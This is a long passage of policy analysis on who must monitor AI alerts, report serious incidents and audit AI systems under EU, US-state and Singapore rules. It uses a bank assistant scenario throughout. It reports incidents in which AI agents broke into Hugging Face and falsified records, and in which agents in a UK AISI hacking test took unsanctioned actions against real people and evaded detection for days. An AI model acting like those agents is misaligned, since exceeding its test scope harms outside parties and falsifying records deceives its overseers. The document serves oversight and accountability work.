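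Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks the law in a way that harms people across several EU countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

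Article 25 requires the software firm and the developer to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer will give. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The Act sets no deadline for the developer to pass on an alert, so the companies have to set one in the contract.

Article 25 also covers a company that changes a system's purpose. If the bank used its fee assistant to assess overdraft applications, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would have to share its documentation and the failures it knows about, and give the bank access for testing. It would not have to do any of this if it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so sellers of general-purpose assistants have a reason to include that prohibition in their terms.

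### An alert about refused overdrafts

Suppose it is 2028 and the high-risk rules apply. At 02:10 on a Monday, the monitoring vendor's tool detects that the assistant is refusing most applicants from a few postcodes with many ethnic-minority residents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives almost the same case as an example of a serious incident. In its version, a model's use of postcodes leads to systematic loan refusals in minority neighbourhoods.

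| When | What happens | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 02:40 | The duty manager stops the assistant from deciding applications | Article 26 |
| Monday 10:00 | Bank staff confirm the pattern and identify a serious incident | Article 26 |
| By Tuesday 10:00 | The bank tells the software firm, then the authority | Article 26, with the 24-hour limit from the draft guidance |
| By Wednesday 10:00 | If the software firm hasn't answered, its reporting duty passes to the bank | Article 26, with the 24-hour limit from the draft guidance |
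| Within 15 days | The software firm reports the incident | Article 73 |
| Within 7 days of that report | The authority takes appropriate measures | Article 73 |

Under the rule for Wednesday, the duty passes to the bank when the software firm doesn't answer, much like the timer in a closed loop. The rule is not yet secure because it depends on guidance that the Commission was supposed to issue by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and does not appear to have finished it. Without the guidance, the Act's text has only the word "immediately" and a provision for a deployer that "is not able to reach" the provider.

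Both the bank and the software firm must report this incident to the authority. The duplication is useful because the software firm can't keep the problem quiet by doing nothing. It also avoids the worst of the volunteer's dilemma, since neither company fulfils its duty by waiting for the other. But the authority will receive two accounts of one event and need a way to match them, such as a shared alert number.

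The software firm must investigate without delay, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The European Commission's draft counts software updates, configuration changes and edited log files as possible alterations, so a quick repair could break the rules. The firm can avoid this by sending an incomplete report early and keeping a copy of the faulty version. But it doesn't control the developer, which might replace the underlying model that same week and make the fault impossible to reproduce. The written agreement under Article 25 would be a good place to require the developer to preserve the old model.

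If the bank had built the assistant itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and would have to inform only the authority. It would also have less to report. Financial firms already report major technology failures under another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, so the AI Act requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights, which would still include refusing loans by neighbourhood.

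A less severe version of the alert might not count, because the draft would limit this category to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. If the assistant wrongly refused 12 people, the bank would have to decide whether that was large-scale. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for leaving the threshold of seriousness vague, and two companies that must both act could easily disagree about it.

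The draft is also poorly suited to incidents that no single system caused. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft assumes one system and one failure, and gives the example of German fuel-pricing algorithms that pushed prices up by reacting to each other. The bank would face a smaller version of this problem with the fraudster who exploits two vendors' tools, because each vendor could truthfully report that its own tool had worked.

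### The overdraft fee again

The assistant in the original alert, about the overdraft fee, doesn't judge anyone's creditworthiness, so it isn't high-risk and almost none of these duties apply. Someone still has to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system. But the AI Act doesn't require the bank to monitor the answers, report to the developer or name an overseer, and it doesn't require the developer to ask the bank for reports.

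| Event | Bank | Provider of the system | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant refuses applicants by neighbourhood (from December 2027) | Suspend it, inform the provider and the authority | Investigate and report | Give the help agreed in writing |
| Assistant quotes the wrong fee | No duty to act | No duty to act | No duty to act |
| Model breaks into another company's systems | No duty to act | No duty to act | Report, if the incident is within the law's scope |

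The table covers only AI-specific law. Under consumer protection and financial rules, the bank is still accountable to customers who paid a fee they had been told didn't exist, and a leak of customers' details could require a separate report under data protection law. Those rules give the bank a good reason to read its alerts, but they put much less pressure on the developer to respond when the bank reports a problem.

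### Responsibility inside a developer

The third row of the table covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to track and report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the code has limited legal effect. Signing it does not create a presumption that a developer has obeyed the law, and a developer that refuses to sign must still meet Article 55 in some other way.

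The code's Commitment 8 divides responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an October report on interpreting it, names four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These correspond roughly to the following people in the code.

| Responsibility | Typical holder | Main task |
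|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Supervise how executives manage the risk |
| Ownership | An executive who runs research or products | Manage the risk and respond to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer or head of safety | Help the owners and check on them |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit | Tell the board whether the arrangements work |

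The person in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. This separation would have been useful at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what another team had seen in May. A risk officer who received reports from both groups could have connected the outage to the May observation, but only if the May team had thought it worth reporting.

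The code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. This addresses the complaint about named owners who have only a title. But Commitment 8, like Britain's regime for senior managers, works at the executive level. It makes someone answerable for the response to an incident without specifying who answers an overnight alert. According to the Commission's report, the division of responsibilities is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification. The report includes a detailed checklist for developers.

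act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the EU's incident reporting template. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These updates make the template closer to a closed loop than Article 73, which requires only a complete report.

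OpenAI's agents seem to fit the five-day category. If the five days began on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face matched the stolen credentials, a first report was due by 25 July. Hennis doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). Herbosch argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

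An exemption for research is probably one source of doubt. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release. Most of the agents in the incident were copies of an unreleased model, but some were copies of a public one. If only the unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it didn't have to report the incident, although the damage to Hugging Face would have been about the same.

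### California and New York

The two American laws apply to developers and ask nothing of a deployer such as the bank. They set different deadlines for a similar report. (Illinois's new law and a voluntary White House accord add outside audits.)

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue over $500 million |
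| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Learning of it or determining that it happened, depending on the version |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation |

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. The second is loss of control over a model, again resulting in death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent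 risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

These definitions leave out a lot. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so it could count in California only as deception. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records, and they were in a test of hacking, not of deception. The developer would be the first to judge whether the agents showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Tumbler Ridge shooting falls well outside the definitions. It killed eight people, and nobody had lost control of a model.

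New York's lawmakers rewrote the RAISE Act after its first passage to follow California's law more closely, but they kept a 72-hour reporting deadline instead of adopting California's 15 days. That difference matters less if companies can choose when the period begins. Under the bill the legislature passed in 2025, it began when a developer learned of an incident or had enough information to reasonably believe one had happened. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December, her office described the period as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. A developer that takes three weeks to go from reasonable belief to a determination could be on time under the second description and more than two weeks late under the first. It is safer to count from the moment of reasonable belief.

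SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. If a developer promised in its framework to answer every severe alert within 30 minutes, leaving one unanswered could itself be a violation. The state can use this to enforce good practice, but the risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less.

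### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is written for organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build or buy them. It therefore suits the bank's assistant better than most of the laws do. It recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do, making people meaningfully accountable for it, putting technical controls in place and helping users act responsibly.

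The framework recommends dividing responsibilities clearly within the organisation and with outside parties such as model developers and tool vendors, deciding which actions need a person's approval, and monitoring the agent after launch. The bank could apply all this to the overdraft alert without asking whether fee questions are high-risk. But the framework sets no reporting deadlines or fines, and it can't make a developer agree to anything. The bank would mainly use it as a checklist, and perhaps as an argument in negotiations.

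### Can a company avoid knowing?

Most of these deadlines are counted from when a company "becomes aware" of an incident or "discovers" it. If the alert about refused overdrafts sits unread in a shared inbox, the countdown may never start.

Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's draft guidance defines awareness, and the term has at least three possible meanings. A company might become aware when somebody with authority understands what has happened, when any employee receives the information, or when a reasonably careful company would have found out. Suppose somebody opens an alert 11 days after it arrives. The company still has 15 days to report if awareness begins when somebody reads the alert, but only four if it begins when the alert arrives.

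Other EU rules differ on when a company counts as aware of an incident. Guidance on medical devices starts the reporting period on the day the first employee or representative of the manufacturer receives information about a potentially serious incident, so an unread message could start it. The Commission's draft already takes its examples of serious health harm from that guidance and could easily adopt this rule too. Guidance on data protection law is more lenient. A company counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has exposed personal data, though it is also expected to investigate promptly.

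It is also unclear whose awareness counts. Article 73 sets the limit at 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The phrase may cover only cases where the deployer has to report because it can't reach the provider. But it could also mean that the software firm's 15 days start when the bank becomes aware. If so, a bank that waited ten days before calling would leave the firm only five days to report. The draft doesn't settle this, since its explanation of the 15-day limit mentions only the provider, while its explanation of the two-day limit mentions "provider/deployer".

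For high-risk systems, the question matters less than it first appears, because ignoring alerts would avoid one violation by committing another. A provider that never reads its alerts may be able to argue that it didn't report late, but it would have trouble showing that it "actively and systematically" analysed its data. A deployer that never reads them would have trouble showing that it monitored the system. Hiring another company to read the alerts probably wouldn't help either, because courts often treat what a company's agent learns while working for it as known to the company, though the rules vary by country.

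For systems that aren't high-risk, nobody has a duty under the AI Act to look at the overdraft alert or report it, so not looking carries no penalty under that Act. SB 53 falls in between. It has no general duty to monitor, so if a large developer discovers nothing, its legal exposure comes mainly from the promises in its own framework.

### Do reporting duties make companies look harder?

The case for reporting duties is that a deadline leads providers to make someone responsible for alerts. A provider with 15 days to report will probably have to decide in advance who reads its alerts, who judges whether an incident is serious and who writes to the authority. Authorities that receive many reports can also notice a fault that appeared only once at each of 30 banks. The European Commission's draft calls this an early warning system and lists it first among the aims of Article 73.

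The argument against a duty that applies only once a company knows of a problem is that it can discourage the company from looking. Suppose a company's logs contain a reportable problem, and finding and reporting it would cost £300,000 in legal fees and lost business. If the company doesn't look, there is a 10% chance that somebody else exposes the problem, at a cost to the company of £1 million. Not looking therefore costs £100,000 on average, so a company that considered only its own interests would not read the logs. If the law also penalised failing to monitor, raising the cost of exposure to £4 million, not looking would cost £400,000 on average and reading the logs would be cheaper.

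That is a good argument for combining a duty to report with a duty to look, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. The combination works only if somebody occasionally checks that companies comply. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected value of the £4 million penalty would be only £200,000, and the company would stop looking again.

There is little direct evidence from AI, because the main duties are new or have not yet taken effect. OpenAI's report to the EU shows that a company may file a report even when it is unclear whether it has to, but the break-in was already public by July, so staying silent would have achieved little.

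Research on data breach laws offers some help. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used differences in when American states adopted these laws to estimate their effect. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. Companies may have protected data better to avoid an embarrassing announcement, or customers may have protected themselves after receiving one. The study can't show whether companies monitored their systems more closely.

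Evidence from aviation suggests that punishment can suppress reports. In 2001 Denmark made reporting by air traffic controllers confidential and largely exempt from penalties. Reports to its air traffic control company rose from about 15 a year to over 900 in the first year. The number of incidents surely did not rise 60-fold, so most must have gone unreported before. These controllers feared for their own jobs, whereas the AI laws mainly threaten companies. The evidence therefore applies most to the night analyst, who will be slower to phone the duty manager about a possible serious incident if the last person who did so was blamed for it.

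## What can auditors and outside evaluators answer for?

A duty to monitor does little unless somebody checks that companies carry it out. An auditor can check whether the bank's staff read their alerts and act on them. An outside evaluator, such as a government AI institute, helps in a different way, by running a model to find out what it can do. During the test, the evaluator is operating an AI system and has to watch it, just as the bank has to watch its assistant.

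An auditor who fails to notice that nobody read the overnight inbox has done a bad audit, but reading the inbox wasn't her job. An evaluator, however, is directly responsible if its own agents attack a stranger's computer.

### Why the auditor shouldn't read the alerts

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition of an audit. Auditors would lose that independence if their firm also did the daily monitoring. Suppose the bank is short of night staff and pays its audit firm to take over the inbox. In March, the firm's auditors find that 30 alerts went unread in November. Their own colleagues should have read them, and the firm could lose the monitoring contract if the auditors report the lapse. Even scrupulous auditors would struggle, because if the night team routinely closes a certain alert as harmless, the auditors may well have picked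 up the same habit. Since 2002, American law has similarly barred accounting firms from keeping the books of listed companies they audit.

The bank's internal audit team could look every month and already knows the systems. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

A yearly audit can also make other people less careful. Suppose the head of digital services used to review the unanswered alerts every Friday, but stops because the auditor will do it in March. The average time before somebody notices an unanswered alert then rises from three or four days to about six months. It is unclear how often this happens, but Shen and colleagues suspected that reviewers had a similar effect in their teams of AI agents. The bank should keep the Friday check, and the auditor should check whether it took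 place.

An auditor who finds an open alert about a continuing problem should phone the alert's owner that day instead of waiting to raise it in her report. The call doesn't make her responsible for later alerts.

### An audit of the bank's alerts

The auditor starts by checking that every type of alert has an owner. She asks the monitoring vendor, the host platform and the developer each for a list of every alert they can send to the bank, and compares the lists with the bank's register. If she started from the register, she would miss any alert that nobody had registered. She then phones the owners, at night if the role covers nights, and asks what they can switch off without permission.

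Next, she traces a random sample of alerts to closure. She draws the sample from the monitoring tool's log rather than the bank's ticket system, because she is looking for alerts that never became tickets. For each alert, she looks for evidence of every stage of the closed loop. For example, if the duty manager says he blocked overdraft questions, she checks for an entry in the assistant's change log. If the bank marked an alert as closed but has no evidence that anyone acted or had a reason not to, she counts it as a failure.

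Much of that evidence may be gone by March, because most providers delete conversations within 30 days. Verma and colleagues list poor logging and incomplete documentation among the main obstacles to auditing AI. A simple solution is to pick five alerts a month instead of 60 once a year. The bank could also save the relevant conversation with each alert.

The third step is to send test alerts without warning. At three on a Sunday morning, the auditor uses the vendor's tool to page the duty manager with realistic wrong answers about overdraft fees. Only one senior manager knows about the test, and can call it off if a real emergency begins. If the duty manager blocks overdraft questions, a few customers will have to phone the call centre, but it is worth that inconvenience to find out that he can do it. The senior manager should step in before anyone does something harder to undo. Tests need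 to be fairly rare, or staff will start to assume that any odd alert is a test.

Finally, she measures the time to action, from when the tool raised the alert to when the response took effect. The time to acknowledgement is easier to measure but much less useful. Averages can mislead here. If the bank deals with nine alerts in 20 minutes each and a tenth in 30 hours, the average is 3 hours and 18 minutes, which is not close to any of the actual times. A better report gives the share of alerts handled within the bank's deadline (here 90%) and the longest delay, with separate figures for nights and weekends.

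### What sixty alerts can show

Suppose the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen alerts and finds no failures. If the bank mishandles a share p of its alerts, the chance of finding no failures in the sample is (1 − p)^60. That chance is 5% when p is about 4.9% and smaller when p is higher. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

Dividing three by the number of alerts checked gives a good approximation for samples of about 30 or more. The exact figures follow.

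| Alerts checked, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the bank gets four alerts a night that need a decision, it gets 1,460 a year. A failure rate of 4.9% would mean about 71 mishandled alerts, and the auditor could still have found none of them in a sample of 60. One failure in that sample would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to nearly 8%.

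The sample is even weaker evidence about particular kinds of alert. If a tenth of the alerts arrive on weekend nights, only about six of the 60 will be from those shifts, and six clean alerts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. If ten of the year's 1,460 alerts were severe, the sample has a 66% chance of missing all of them. The auditor should therefore check every severe alert and sample the rest. She also has to choose the alerts herself, because these calculations don't hold if the bank's staff pick them.

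Twelve test alerts in a year, all answered, would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 22%. The tests are still worth doing, because a single unanswered one can reveal a disconnected phone or an inbox that belongs to nobody.

### Problems that never raised an alert

This arithmetic doesn't cover problems that the monitors missed. If the vendor set its threshold too high, the assistant could quote the wrong overdraft fee for months without triggering an alert, and the bank could still have handled all 60 sampled alerts perfectly. This is a real concern because people, rather than monitors, reported more than a third of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services.

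To look for such problems, the auditor needs to start from something other than the alerts. She could take 60 customer complaints about wrong answers and check whether each has a matching alert. If 20 don't, the monitoring missed a third of the problems in those complaints. She could also ask the vendor to run 50 answers that she knows are wrong through a copy of its tool. This would test the monitor itself, unlike a test alert, which tests the people who respond to it. Neither method would find a mistake that no customer has noticed and the auditor hasn't thought of.

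### When an evaluator's own test goes wrong

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found in July 2026 that its monitoring had been too slow. It was running a hacking challenge with agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

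In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen of these involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, and the other two came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, though it says that several came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on someone outside being vigilant.

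The activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models.

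Once AISI had an alert, its staff read it, looked at what the agent had done and quickly stopped everything. They could easily have explained the alert away, as OpenAI's responders may have done on 27 June, because this test also asked agents to hack. The failure was in detection, since up to three days passed before any monitor raised an alert. AISI had relied on general security monitoring, which was triggered by the route the data took. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

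AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing platform the agents had used, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had interacted with. It also contacted other affected parties and is investigating further with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Record reports that AISI went back over all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. AISI also plans an outside review by METR, which helped investigate OpenAI.

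AISI is now adding real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's scope. Staff will have to justify giving agents internet access, which had been the default for these tests. AISI is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

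METR has missed a warning sign too. In March, a thief stole one of its access keys and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits for public models (METR, 2026). METR's staff were accustomed to heavy usage and to strange error messages that turned out to mean nothing. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone. METR has since widened its monitoring, worked to remove uninformative alerts, and added spending alerts where it could.

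An evaluator's ordinary work can look much like an attack or a theft, so real warnings are unusually easy to dismiss. The evaluator may also have turned off the filters that would otherwise stop a model. Before a test begins, the evaluator should therefore arrange for someone to monitor it who can end it at any hour, and prepare a list of people to call at the developer and elsewhere.

### What METR could check at OpenAI

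METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face illustrates what an outsider can and can't verify. On 29 July, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, mostly about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and added the question of whether the design of the test had contributed.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two (29–31 July and 5–6 August), they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They also received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which OpenAI had copied on 20 July, and spoke in some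 depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Wijk and colleagues tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. An auditor who samples from the monitoring tool's log uses the same principle, comparing one set of records with another that the company did not select to match it.

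The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not question the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. In return, Wijk and colleagues could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they were unable to describe. They wrote that it had not. This is a good arrangement because readers at least learn when something important is missing.

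Investigators who depend on developers' invitations have a reason to be tactful even when they aren't paid. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and spent roughly $400,000 worth of credits on the analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

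The main limitation for alert handling was that METR's scope did not include OpenAI's own response. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report. To find out how staff handled the alert of 27 June, an auditor would need the paging records, the responders' notes and interviews with the people on call that day.

### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require some developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act goes further than the laws in California and New York, which don't require an independent audit. It covers developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so it doesn't apply to the bank.

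The auditor must check whether the developer complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which the Act defines almost as narrowly as California does. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to carry them out and given them enough power. This comes close to checking that someone with real authority is responsible for alerts, but only at the executive level. The Act doesn't require the auditor to trace a sample of alerts or send a test alert. The duty to report critical incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the audit doesn't clearly cover it.

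The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest," so it's unclear whether free credits like those METR accepted would count.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

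If the auditor finds a serious departure from the rules, the report must include an explanation and any recommendations. The Act doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, and it sets no deadline for fixing the problem. The attorney general can sue a developer that has broken its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. That gives the developer a reason to fix the problem, but nobody is required to confirm that it has done so.

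The Act is stricter about warnings from employees. A large developer must let staff who work on critical safety risks report a serious danger anonymously, and must then update them each month on its investigation and what it has done. Its officers and directors must hear about these reports at least once a quarter, except for any that accuse them. A similar rule for the auditor's findings would have made the audit much stronger.

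### What the White House accord adds

The accord has an earlier deadline but is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

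On 3 December, the White House announced dates for some of these steps. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then.

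| | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an outside auditor | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million | The six companies that signed |
| When | Every year from 2028 | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Does it cover alert handling? | Partly, through incident response and internal controls | In general terms, through monitoring and detection |
| Who pays the auditor? | The developer, whatever the result | Not specified, but presumably the company |
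| Who must act on a finding? | Nobody specific | The internal team and the board committee |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The accord covers alert handling more directly than the Illinois law does, because an unanswered alert is a fairly clear sign that monitoring isn't working as intended. But an auditor could read that phrase narrowly and check only that the software raises alerts. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no detailed standards for what an auditor must test, doesn't identify the auditors and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

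The December announcement confuses matters further. As quoted by CNA, the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If that means monitoring the models day to day, next year's audit would have to cover the auditor's own work. The accord's original wording is better, and the companies should put it in the auditors' contracts.

Another gap is who counts as a qualified auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring her business, but her question is fair. California has begun to address it with new laws, signed in October, that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

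Unlike SB 315, the accord specifies who must act on a finding, but it makes the internal team and the board committee each responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems. Directors who meet a few times a year could easily assume that the team is dealing with a finding, while the team waits for the board to approve the money. The companies could settle this in the minimum standards due in January by giving each finding one owner and a deadline, and by having the auditor confirm the fix before anyone closes the finding.
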